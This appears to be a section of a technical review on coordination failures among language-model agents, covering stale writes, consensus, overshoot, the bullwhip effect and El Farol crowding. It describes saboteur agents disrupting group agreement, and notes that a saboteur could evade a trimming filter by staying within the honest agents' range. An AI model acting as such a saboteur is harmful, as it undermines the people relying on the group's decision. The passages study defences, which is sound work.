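*S-Bus* applies optimistic control to text that agents share through a server. The server records which version of each item an agent has read. When the agent tries to write, the server rejects the write if any of those items has changed, and the agent has to read again and redo its work. In tests with 427,308 conflicts, the server let no stale writes through. PostgreSQL and Redis did equally well with the same checks, so existing databases can already prevent stale writes.

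The tests also measured starvation. When all agents wrote to one shared item, about 68% of attempts failed with four agents and 87% with sixteen. To have a 95% chance of success, an agent needed up to 22 attempts with sixteen agents and 28 with thirty-two. The default limit is five. In an earlier run with sixteen agents, where 85.6% of attempts failed, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 54% of the time. (*S-Bus* gives 47%, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) When each agent wrote to its own item, every first attempt succeeded.

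Getting more edits accepted can make the result worse. In one experiment, four agents edited a single item, such as a plan for an investment portfolio. Without the checks, later edits replaced earlier ones, and a model acting as judge found contradictions in 86% of the final texts. With the checks, agents retried until most of their edits were in, and the judge found contradictions in every final text. For example, one edit might set the share of equities at 65% and the next at 60%. The number of commits was a poor measure of progress here, because it rose while the text became less coherent.

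An agent may also act on outdated information in its own context. In one workload, only 26% of agents' references to shared items came with a fresh read in the same step. For the rest, the agents relied on what they had read or written earlier. The server can catch some of these cases by keeping its record for the whole session, but it can't check an item that an agent got another way, such as from a message.

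In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026), who also wrote *S-Bus*, describes a detector for agents that commit work based on a stale read. Machine-checked proofs show that the detector finds exactly the cases it should, and that two of the protected systems never allow this kind of error. The proofs don't cover liveness, which is whether the agents eventually make progress. A system that rejected every commit would also never allow a stale one, so such a proof can't rule out starvation or livelock.

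Khan measured lower costs than *CoAgent* did. Locking raised costs by at most about 1.6 times with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and optimistic control added about one generation per abort. The two sets of results are compatible, because an abort discards the work done since the last check, which is a single response in Khan's tests but can be a whole task in *CoAgent*'s.

### How many failures are really about concurrency?

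Yang and colleagues argue that many failures people describe as poor communication or coordination are concurrency problems, and that developers should address them in software before trying to improve the agents' conversations. Suppose one agent announces a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. The timing caused this failure, since every message was clear and correct.

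The best evidence for separating agents' work comes from a coding system called CAID. Agents that each had their own copy of the code, with checks when the copies merged, succeeded on 63.3% of tasks, compared with 57.2% for a single agent. Agents in a shared workspace did slightly worse than the single agent, at 55.5%. These results suggest that even well-separated agents gained only about six percentage points over one.

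Their estimate of how common these failures are is less convincing. They count 67.1% of the failures in the Silo-Bench benchmark as concurrency failures, and the largest group of these (37.2%) is agents that submitted an answer too early. A rule making every agent wait for the others might have prevented those, but an agent can also submit early because it wrongly believes it has finished. They also blame stale reads and inconsistent state for the 36.9% of failures that MAST attributes to misalignment between agents, although MAST didn't classify them that way.

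Khan's detector found no stale reads in 600 of MAST's logs. It could process only about half of the published logs, and few of those contained agents that read and wrote the same item, so the result doesn't prove that stale reads are rare everywhere. But it does make the MAST figure poor evidence for them.

In another of Khan's tests, agents that shared a workspace with named fields produced stale reads in 90 of 100 sessions. Agents in five other set-ups, whose tools kept no shared state, produced none in 500 sessions. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues limiting their argument to agents with shared state. However, not all stale reads do damage. When Khan reran agents with the fresh value in place of the stale one, an agent reviewing a document changed its decision every time, while an agent writing a definition never did.

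Yang and colleagues argue that existing database solutions need redesigning for agents, because locks block other agents for too long and restarts waste too much computation. They suggest, among other changes, telling an agent why its write failed, for example because another agent has just changed the same function, instead of only telling it to retry. The agent could then choose different work or contact the other agent. They don't measure these trade-offs, and they acknowledge that their framework may not fit systems that rely on less explicit coordination.

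### Why no procedure can guarantee a decision

Locks and transactions protect a resource while agents use it. Sometimes a group also has to choose one thing together, such as a plan or a leader, which computer scientists call consensus. A consensus procedure should be safe, meaning that no two participants decide differently, and live, meaning that every participant that keeps working eventually decides.

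Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group will both reach a decision and agree on it if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant might stop without warning. The others can't tell whether a silent participant has stopped or is just slow. They may wait forever for its message, but if they go ahead without it, the message might arrive later and turn out to have supported a different decision.

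The proof starts from a situation in which either outcome is still possible. It then shows that messages can always be delivered in an order that keeps both outcomes possible, even though every message eventually arrives. An unlucky sequence of delays can therefore keep the participants exchanging messages without ever deciding.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of agreement, but it doesn't imply that agreement is rare. Practical procedures always stay safe and reach a decision once messages arrive reasonably promptly. Others make random choices, which the theorem doesn't cover, and eventually decide with probability one. Timeouts are harder to set for agents than for servers because an agent that has been thinking for ten minutes looks the same as one that has crashed.

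Paxos, a widely used procedure devised by Lamport, shows how participants can block each other even when nobody has stopped. A participant that wants to propose a plan first chooses a number and asks a majority to promise to ignore all lower numbers. Only then does it put its plan to them. Two rivals can interfere with each other like this:

1. A chooses number 1 and gets promises from a majority.
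2. Before A can put its plan forward, B chooses 2 and gets promises from a majority.
3. A puts its plan forward under number 1. The majority refuses it, so A chooses 3 and gets new promises.
4. B puts its plan forward under number 2. The majority refuses it, so B chooses 4.

The two rivals can keep responding to each other forever without deciding anything, which is a true livelock. The usual remedy is to let only one participant make proposals, and a random wait before each new attempt also helps. Slow agents would make the problem worse, because a rival has minutes to interfere if a model has to run between getting the promises and proposing its plan. That gap shrinks to milliseconds if the agent writes its plan first and ordinary software carries out the steps.

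### Groups that talk but do not decide

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of agents on about the easiest version of this problem. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to agree on one of those starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. In each round, every agent sent everyone a number and a short justification, and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

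Across 600 runs without saboteurs, groups reached a valid agreement 41.6% of the time. Most failures were timeouts, and agreement on an invalid number was rare. By Ho and colleagues' deadline test, the groups that timed out had stalled, even though every agent was still active. A timeout alone doesn't show whether the numbers never matched, too few agents voted to stop, or the group was just slow.

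The groups lacked a shared way to choose among equally good options. A simple rule, such as "everyone adopts the lowest starting number", would have solved the problem. All the agents saw the same numbers, so they would have agreed after one exchange. The Fischer, Lynch and Paterson result can't explain these failures, because the rounds were synchronized and every message arrived.

Groups running Qwen3-14B agreed in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for groups running the smaller Qwen3-8B. Both models are far weaker than current leading models, so these rates are weak evidence of how those would perform. Success also fell with group size, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

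Even with no saboteurs present, Qwen3-14B groups agreed in 59.1% of runs when the prompt warned that there might be some, compared with 75.4% when it didn't. Groups without the warning also took half as long. A plausible reason is that an agent watching for sabotage is slower to accept another agent's number or to believe that everyone has finished.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four real saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents. A single saboteur made the success rate collapse. The saboteurs kept groups from deciding at all, but rarely got them to accept an invalid number.

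### Trimming the extreme values

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked whether a classical technique could help. In a similar game, 15 honest agents running a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, had to hold the same number after a fixed number of rounds. Saboteurs tried to pull some agents' numbers up and others' down. In classical theory, a reliable procedure exists if fewer than a third of the participants are saboteurs, which allows up to seven alongside 15 honest agents. The agents often failed with far fewer saboteurs.

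The technique filters the others' numbers before an agent sees them. Software sorts the numbers and removes a fixed count from each end, usually equal to the number of saboteurs. Suppose the numbers are 1, 18, 20, 23, 25, 48 and 49, and there are two saboteurs. Removing two from each end leaves 20, 23 and 25. An agent that then moves towards the others chooses from a range of 5 instead of 48. The filter is a form of damping because it limits how far any one message can move the group.

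When every agent could receive messages from all the others, the filter raised the rate of agreement to about 100%. In one comparison with ten runs per setting, unfiltered groups agreed in 10% of runs with two saboteurs and 30% with four, while filtered groups agreed in every run. Extra rounds did not help unfiltered groups with six saboteurs, which never agreed in 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The filter helped even without saboteurs. In a group of 15 honest agents, removing the six lowest and six highest numbers raised agreement from 60% to 100%. This suggests that the agents' own scattered proposals were part of the problem. But that setting leaves only about three numbers, so filtering largely determines the outcome before any model runs.

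The results depend on the network and on how the saboteurs behave. In a network where agents heard only some of the others, unfiltered groups already agreed most of the time with up to four saboteurs, and the filter added little. The saboteurs didn't know about the filter and pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. This is probably why it kept working with more saboteurs than the theory allows. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer saboteur could evade the filter by staying within the honest agents' range.

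The filter also works only on values that have an order. Two database designs have no highest or lowest, so a group choosing between them would need a different rule, such as software that counts votes and breaks ties by a fixed ranking of the agents.

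## When do agents correcting the same quantity overshoot?

Agents that control a real quantity, such as the number of machines in a pool, can overshoot a fixed target even when they all agree on it. Each agent's correction changes what the others will read next. Agents in a voting game have no fixed target and succeed if they settle on any number they all accept.

### Three careful agents and one pool of machines

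Suppose a job needs 20 machines and the pool has 10, so the error is 10. An agent that corrects 80% of any error it sees adds 8 machines and leaves the pool 2 short. If two such agents see the shortage at the same moment, each adds 8 and the pool has 6 too many. Three agents leave it with 14 too many, which is a larger error than the original 10.

If n agents see an error e and each corrects a fraction k of it at the same time, the next error is (1 − nk)e. The factor 1 − nk is the loop gain.

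| Agents, each with k = 0.8 | Loop gain | Error in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 10, 2, 0.4, 0.08 |
| Two | −0.6 | 10, −6, 3.6, −2.2 |
| Three | −1.4 | 10, −14, 19.6, −27.4 |

The error shrinks only while nk is below 2. If the agents correct different fractions, the sum of those fractions replaces nk. One or two agents stay within the limit, but a third pushes the group over it. Agents that are stable alone can therefore be unstable together, and a developer who tests each agent separately won't find the fault.

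With three agents, this pool ends up jumping between 0 and 48 machines forever, because agents can't remove machines that don't exist.

The agents overshoot because they all act on the same reading. If the three agents took turns and each saw the previous agent's result, the error would fall from 10 to 2, then 0.4, then 0.08 within a single round. Copies of one model can also swing because they all pick the same option at once, but agents don't have to be alike to overshoot.

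### Why old readings lower the limit

If each agent acts on a reading that is one step old, the next error is the current error minus nk times the previous one. If the error is multiplied by a constant z at every step, then z² = z − nk. When nk is above ¼, the solutions are complex, so the error oscillates, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √(nk) per step. The swings shrink only if nk is below 1, half the earlier limit. When nk is exactly 1, an error of 10 goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and then repeats.

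Dividing the correction evenly among the agents can therefore fail. If each of n agents corrects 1/n of the error, nk is 1. This removes the error in one step when readings are fresh, but makes the error oscillate indefinitely when they are one step old.

For readings that are d steps old, the limit on nk is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which keeps falling as d grows.

| Age of reading | Limit on nk | Most agents at k = 0.8 | Most agents at k = 0.2 |
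|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 step | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 steps | 0.62 | None | 3 |
| 3 steps | 0.45 | None | 2 |
| 5 steps | 0.28 | None | 1 |

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats a model's response time as an ordinary delay between sensor and controller, so the classical methods for delayed loops apply.

*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) comes closest to testing this arithmetic on language model agents. The agents worked on eight numeric questions with known answers. In each round, a program calculated a correction from an old version of an agent's answer and told the agent to follow that correction along with its peers' estimates. The agents passed the delayed correction on, and some models followed it more exactly than others. Because the program imposed the correction rule, this is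 weak evidence about natural behaviour, as the paper acknowledges. An audit also found that the real delays were one step shorter than labelled, and the researchers did not rerun the tests.

### Two agents tuning one radio network

Agents with different goals can overshoot even when each controls its own quantity. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Natanzi and Tang, September 2026) reports tests of this on a 5G mobile network with a simulated radio. The network divides its capacity into 51 blocks. One agent tries to keep latency low by controlling how many blocks delay-sensitive users may receive. It raises this quota by two blocks when their delay exceeds 18 milliseconds. The other agent tries to save capacity by capping the total number of blocks. It lowers the cap by two blocks when less than 72% of the capped capacity is in use. Each agent acts every five seconds and doesn't know about the other.

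Both agents in these tests followed simple fixed rules and used no language model. Natanzi and Tang chose such rules so that they could attribute any instability to the interaction and not to an agent's reasoning.

Their analysis describes each agent by its best response to the other. The latency agent's best response to a given cap is the smallest quota that keeps the delay within the limit. The saving agent's best response to a given quota is the largest cap that still meets the target for use. On a busy network, a lower cap calls for a larger quota, and a larger quota leads to a lower cap. The gain g is the product of the absolute slopes of the two best responses. For example, if cutting the cap by one block raises the quota by 1.2 blocks, and each extra block of quota lowers the cap by 1.1 blocks, then g is 1.32, and a one-block cut in the cap leads to a further cut of 1.32 blocks.

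Natanzi and Tang argue that the agents enter a cycle if g is above one near the balance point, where both targets are just met:

1. The loop delay is about seven seconds, so an agent takes two steps before the first one shows up in its readings. It overshoots by at least four blocks.
2. Because g is above one, each trip round the loop enlarges the overshoot, so the system can't stay near the balance point.
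3. The quota and the cap have limits and move in whole steps, so the system has finitely many states and must eventually repeat itself. Since the balance point is unstable, the repetition is a cycle.

The last step of the argument has a gap. An unstable balance point means the system won't settle there, but it could still settle at one of its limits. The two responses push it toward a limit, since a lower cap leads to a larger quota and then to a still lower cap, which is runaway feedback in one direction rather than oscillation. Natanzi and Tang present the argument as a sketch and defer the complete proof.

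To stop the conflict, they placed a program called an arbiter between the agents and the network. It accepts a change only if the quotas still fit under the cap, nobody has changed the same quantity in the past eight seconds, and the change is at least one block. When proposals conflict, it puts protecting latency first. Eight seconds is longer than the loop delay, so each accepted change to a quantity is based on a reading that reflects all earlier changes to it. From this they argue that the changes must stop at a workable setting, though not necessarily a good one.

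They ran each set-up five times, with two surges in traffic per run. The table gives averages, and movement excludes the first 40 seconds.

| Set-up | Movement of the cap | Latency target missed | Other users' speed target missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 blocks | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Latency agent only | 0 blocks | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents | 8.4 blocks | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents and arbiter | 0.4 blocks | 92.9% | 0.3% |

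The arbiter clearly steadied the network, mostly by enforcing its simplest rule, that the cap cannot fall below the sum of the quotas. That rule accounted for 537 of the 548 rejected proposals. The eight-second wait accounted for the other 11, and the minimum size for none, because the agents always moved two blocks at a time. The system typically settled with quotas of 26 and 18 under a cap of 44. At that point the latency agent could not take more and the saving agent could not cut further, so they were deadlocked. Natanzi and Tang suggest letting an agent request a larger quota and a larger cap together, which would break the deadlock.

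The tests are less convincing about the cause. Natanzi and Tang say that neither agent produces the movement alone, but they never ran the saving agent by itself, and the latency agent cannot move the cap. Other users suffered more with the latency agent alone than with both agents, so the interaction didn't cause that harm. During the second surge, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, and only the last run reached the theory's predicted minimum of four blocks.

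### A stability budget for one agent

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, published in March, analyse a single agent that can change its own controller while it runs. It may tune settings, switch between control methods, rearrange its tools or revise its goal. If it changes nothing and reacts without delay, a disturbance dies away at some rate γ. Every freedom the agent uses, and every delay, takes something from that rate. Eslami and Yu prove that disturbances still die away exponentially if

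γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + (ln ν₁)/T₁ + (ln ν₂)/T₂.

Here ρ limits how fast the agent tunes its settings, η limits how fast it revises its design, and τ is the total delay. T₁ is the average time between switches of control method, and T₂ is the average time between rearrangements of the agent's tools. The remaining symbols describe how strongly each kind of change disturbs the system. The condition is conservative, so a system that violates it may still be stable.

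Switching between two methods can therefore cause instability even if each works well by itself. In a simulated example without delay or tuning, the formula gave a minimum average of 1.30 seconds between switches, and instability set in at about 1.2 seconds. If delay halved γ, the minimum would double to 2.6 seconds, so an agent that thinks slowly should switch methods less often.

The proof covers only a single agent, because an agent can check the whole sum only when it acts alone. If γ is 1 and two agents each use 0.6, both pass their own check, but their total of 1.2 exceeds γ. The pool example had the same problem, because the limit applied to the total correction and each agent knew only its own. Eslami and Yu suggest either a shared budget or a supervisor that regulates the agents, and leave both to future work. They also acknowledge that the sensitivities may be hard to bound for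 a language model. Their simulations used small systems of equations and no language model.

### Orders that swing more at every step

Delay does more damage in a chain, because one agent's overshoot becomes the next agent's demand. Business schools have taught this since the 1960s with the Beer Game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, each player decides only how much to order from the next player up the chain. Goods take about two weeks to arrive. Players pay for unsold stock and pay more for orders they can't yet fill. Only the retailer sees what customers buy.

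The usual result is the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more at each step away from the customer. Suppose every player keeps three weeks' worth of sales in stock, and customer demand rises from 10 cases a week to 11. The retailer replaces the 11 it sold and adds 3 to its stock, so it orders 14. The wholesaler's sales have now risen by 4, so it adds 12 to its stock and orders 26. By the same rule, the distributor orders 74 and the factory brews 266. If customers keep buying 11 cases, the retailer's next order drops back to 11, and that drop also grows at each step up the chain.

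Players make this worse when they forget about goods in transit. A player who is 10 cases short may order 10 this week, 10 next week and 10 the week after, and then receive 30. This is the same mistake as correcting the full error using a reading that is two steps old. It makes k equal to 1, above the limit of 0.62, so even one player can overshoot.

Such chains also exist outside warehouses. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) describes simulated traffic in which language models drive cars and small differences between them grow into large-scale instability. The paper limits this mechanism to agents that interact one after another in a line.

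### How language models play the Beer Game

Every group of researchers that looked for a bullwhip effect among language models found one, but their measurements of its size differ enormously. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides the standard deviation of orders at one stage by that at the stage below. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest ratios of the five models, 19.22 and 28.61. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the variance of orders rose by only 74–82% in groups of DeepSeek or GPT agents, equivalent to a ratio of about 1.3 on the *AIM-Bench* scale. The two studies used different models, prompts and demand patterns, and a ratio can become huge when orders at the lower stage hardly vary, so neither result is a general rate for language models.

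The prompt also affects how much agents overshoot. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave agents different attitudes to risk. Amplification was worst among risk-averse agents, which ordered large safety stocks, and mildest among risk-neutral ones.

Jiang and colleagues also found that, in every condition, agents gave goods in transit less weight than goods already in stock, as people do. This may explain why upgrading a single agent didn't reliably help. Using a stronger reasoning model for just the wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered that agent's own costs but raised the cost of the whole supply chain. Using it for all four agents brought a clear improvement.

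Typical language model agents without built-in reasoning varied their orders nearly as much as typical people, and reasoning models were somewhat steadier. The median variance of orders was 12 to 23 for Jiang and colleagues' four groups of agents, compared with 20 and 31 in two human studies. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models order far more steadily than people do. The average variance was 29 to 58 for the agents and 1,148 and 8,434 for people, but a few extreme players dominate the human averages.

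Low variance isn't always a sign of skill either, because an agent may just be repeating the same order. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine experiments on business decisions with 11 models and found that the models' answers bunched around a few values, while people's were spread out. Llama 70B often responded to uncertainty by choosing one quantity and repeating it. In Jiang and colleagues' game, demand varied randomly around an average of 4, so an agent that ordered 4 every week would have had no variance in its orders, whatever happened to its stock. Such an agent can't start a bullwhip, but it would also ignore a lasting rise in demand. This explanation best fits models without built-in reasoning, the only kind Zhang and colleagues tested.

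Costs are a better test of skill. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, compared agents with teams drawn from more than 100 students. Older models incurred about twice the students' costs. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini incurred costs 33% lower than the students', and the small model Qwen-3 4B incurred costs 77% lower. Newer models have since replaced most of those in these tests, so the older models' poor results are weak evidence about current agents.

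**Sharing information.** Letting agents see each other's stock reduced the swings in some tests:

- In *AIM-Bench*, it cut Qwen-2.5's two ratios from 13.78 to 4.45 and from 23.07 to 10.73. GPT-4o began copying its partners' orders instead, which brought its ratio close to zero.
- Jiang and colleagues found a significant reduction in all four groups, with the median variance falling by between 10% and 41%.
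- Zhang and colleagues found a significant reduction in only two or three of their 11 models. (Their main table and their appendix disagree about Llama 70B.)

Long and colleagues' results suggest that it matters which information agents share. Showing every agent the current customer demand cut costs for all four models they report, by 7–38%. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis helped GPT-4o mini even more, but made more advanced models do worse than they did with current demand alone. Information about stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the swings worse, which conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' result. Customer demand has the advantage that other agents' decisions don't distort it.

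### Identical runs with different results

Long and colleagues ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model. Demand, prompts and rules were identical, but costs varied widely. In the table, spread is the standard deviation as a share of the average.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
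| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

They call this the agent bullwhip. In a given week, the retailer's orders were nearly the same in every run, but the factory's differed widely, and the differences grew from week to week. These differences persisted when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the agents must have created them. A small random difference in one order changes the stock, which changes later orders at that stage and at every stage above it. One good run is therefore poor evidence that a chain of agents is stable.

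Sampling each order 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't reduce the spread. Long and colleagues say this is because the agents lack a sound ordering rule. If most samples are overreactions to a shortage, the most common answer will be too.

The budget cap limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand, which stops panic buying but requires a rough forecast of demand. Its benefit for Qwen is uncertain because the paper gives a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another (the table uses 22%). The cap cut average costs by 25–41% for the other three models.

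Joint training, in which one model learned from the experience of all four positions and four copies of it then played separately, worked best. Training a separate model for each position, on that position's costs alone, gave worse results than no training. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback about the whole system. But the version of joint training they report also scored each agent on its own costs, so the benefit may have come from pooling all four agents' experience in one model.

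### Matching the remedy to the cause

Control engineers have several standard remedies for overshoot. Most have little or no direct evidence from language model agents.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Smaller steps | Control theory; with language models, only the budget cap, which limits extreme orders |
| Dead band | Control theory; the rule never came into play in the radio tests |
| Hysteresis | A proof for one agent by Eslami and Yu |
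| Cooldown | Control theory; a minor part of the radio tests, which used no language models |
| One owner per quantity | Built into the Beer Game, where language models still overshoot |
| Fresher readings | Tested with language models; current customer demand helped, other data gave mixed results |

**Smaller steps** reduce k. They suit agents that share a target, but someone has to set the step size for the whole group, because an agent choosing its own would need to know how many others are correcting the same error. If readings are one time step old, nk must be at most ¼ to avoid overshoot. Four agents would then each correct at most about 6% of the error at a time, so the group would respond slowly to a real change.

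A **dead band** is a range around the target in which agents do nothing. It prevents endless small corrections, such as an agent switching between four and five machines when a job needs four and a half. It doesn't help with large errors, because the loop gain outside the band is unchanged. The band should apply to the size of the error. The arbiter's rule in the radio tests had no effect because it applied to the size of the proposed change.

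**Hysteresis** means using different thresholds for acting and for reversing the action. Suppose an agent adds a machine when load reaches 75% and removes one when it falls to 50%. If four machines are at 80% load, the agent adds a fifth and load falls to 64%, which is between the thresholds, so the agent stops. If three agents follow the same rule at once, the pool grows to seven machines and load falls to 46%. All three then remove a machine, load returns to 80%, and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, the gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the combined effect of all the agents acting together.

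Eslami and Yu prove a version of this for one agent. If a switch requires a score to rise above h or fall below −h, and the score can change by at most M per second, then at least 2h/M seconds pass between switches. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a similar rule for groups, under which an agent may reverse the previous decision only if this improves the result by a minimum amount. The proposal includes no test on language models.

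A **cooldown** is a wait after each change. It should be longer than the loop delay, so that the next agent to act sees the full effect of the last change. It also has to apply to the quantity rather than to each agent, because three agents that each wait ten minutes after their own changes can still all act in the same minute. A ten-minute cooldown on the pool itself makes them take turns. The drawback is that no agent can respond to a sudden surge during the wait.

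Giving each quantity **one owner** reduces n to one, which solves the problem of three agents and one pool. It doesn't remove the owner's delay, and it doesn't solve the conflict in the radio network, where each agent already had its own quantity but changing one affected the other.

**Fresher readings** raise the limit on nk, but by the time an agent acts, its reading is at least as old as the model's response time. One solution is to have something faster than the model make the repeated adjustments. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), a language model chooses the settings once for each operator request, and an ordinary controller makes every adjustment. In the machine pool example, the agents would agree on the target of 20, and a program that reads the pool every second would add and remove machines.

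## Do copies of one model crowd onto the same choice?

The agents that shared a pool of machines overshot because their combined corrections were too large. Agents that each make only a yes-or-no decision can also crowd a resource if they all tend to decide the same way.

### A bar that is pleasant only when others stay away

The economist Brian Arthur described this problem in 1994, using a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. Suppose 100 people decide every week whether to go to the bar, which is unpleasant when more than 60 come. They can't ask one another about their plans, but they all know how many people came in past weeks.

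If everyone expects the same attendance as last week, all 100 go after an empty week and all 100 stay at home after a full one. Attendance swings between 0 and 100, and nobody has a pleasant evening there. A more sophisticated forecasting method doesn't help if everyone uses it. Any shared forecast of 60 or fewer brings all 100 people, and any higher forecast keeps them all away, so the forecast is always wrong by at least 40.

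If each person instead ignores the past and goes with probability 0.6, independently of the others, average attendance is 60, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. Attendance is far steadier, but the bar is still too full in 46% of weeks, because an average of exactly 60 leaves no margin. To bring that share below 5%, each person would have to go with probability 0.52, which leaves eight places empty on average.

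Arthur's own model relied on a variety of forecasting rules. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) explain in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* that each agent keeps several rules and uses whichever has recently been most accurate. Attendance then keeps fluctuating around the limit.

In the minority game, an odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few lookup tables that turn the recent results into a choice. If players remember three rounds, there are 8 possible histories and only 256 possible tables. With 1,001 players, many must be using the same table, and those players make the same choice. Copies of one language model with the same instructions are in a similar position, since they begin with much the same rule.

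### Three or four agents and one or two places

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a small version of Arthur's problem with language models. Groups of three or four agents competed for one or two places over 30 to 100 rounds. The agents had access to the capacity and recent attendance but couldn't communicate. An agent gained a point if it asked for a place when there was room or stayed away when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point.

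If four agents share a resource with two places and each flips a coin, they overload it in 31% of rounds. Groups of smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models can make a group less safe, but they acknowledge that other settings, such as the personalities in the prompts, also varied between runs. Newer models have replaced all six, so the result is weak evidence about capability today.

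Their explanation is that agents that reason alike make similar choices. If the choices of any two agents have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand among N agents is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if they chose independently. For the 100 people at the bar, a correlation of only 0.1 would raise the standard deviation of attendance from 4.9 to about 16.

The formula is right, but correlation alone can't produce an overload rate of 72.5%. With two places, every overload involves at least three requests, so these groups must have averaged at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2, requests per round. That average exceeds the two places available, so the groups made too many requests whether or not those requests were correlated.

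Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They gave all three agents in a group the same personality and offered them one place. The agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, yet groups of trend-followers overloaded the resource in 81% of rounds and groups of optimists in 89%. Three independent agents that each ask for the place 80% of the time would overload it in 90% of rounds. Groups of cautious agents overloaded it in 25%, about the same as agents that ask at random one time in three.

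Copies of a model can crowd a resource in two ways. They can switch choices at the same time, which makes demand swing, or they can share a bias towards requesting the resource, which makes demand too high. Adding randomness helps with the swings, but it only fixes the bias if someone also sets the right probability of making a request.

Mori and Johnson sorted their 154 agents into three types:

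| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which they asked | Average longest wait for a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20% | 74 rounds |

The Conservative agents were close to starvation. No type resembled an agent that asks at random at the right rate. Mori and Johnson call the types "tribes", which is too strong because the agents couldn't communicate and the sorting procedure was set to find three groups. The types also partly reflect the prompts: 73% of agents with an optimistic personality were Opportunistic, and 58% of risk-averse agents were Conservative.

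The types are also hard to reconcile with the headline result. Of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models, 19 were Aggressive. Agents of that type took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. If the 72.5% came from those runs, their agents should have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average.

### What the agents can see

Attendance doesn't always swing or stay far above the limit. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar counted as crowded once 12 agents were inside. The prompt described the bar but gave the agents no task. Agents could message others nearby. Only those inside the bar learned whether it was crowded.

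In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the limit. Agents inside stayed where they were in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable and in 42.4% when it was crowded. The longer an agent had been inside before the bar filled, the more likely it was to remain. In an additional run, groups talked about the crowding and then left together, which made the bar comfortable for the rest.

The set-up probably damped any swings in attendance. Agents moved one square at a time and didn't all learn about a crowd at the same moment, so they couldn't all arrive or leave at once. Even so, the bar ended up a little too full.

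In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied what agents could see. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B played 20 rounds of a bar game. An agent that went to the bar scored 10 if at most six agents went and lost 2 if more did, while an agent that stayed at home scored 1. All the agents saw the previous attendance. Ilami and Heydari then added links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices.

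The group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less, was 192 without links, 196 with 25 links, 154 with 70, and 125 with all 90. Agents tended to avoid the choices that the agents they watched had just made. When they all watch the same agents, they are likely to make the same switch at the same time, which would explain the drop in payoff.

Even the best of these totals is poor. Under the same scoring, agents that flipped coins would average about 510, and a group that sent exactly six agents every round would get 821. A group that never went to the bar would get 128, slightly more than the agents got with full information.

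The group's results also depended on who could see whom. With 40 links, the group did worst (110) when they formed two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, and best (163) when a few agents had many links. By contrast, in games where agents gain by agreeing or by sharing discoveries, more information raised payoffs or made little difference.

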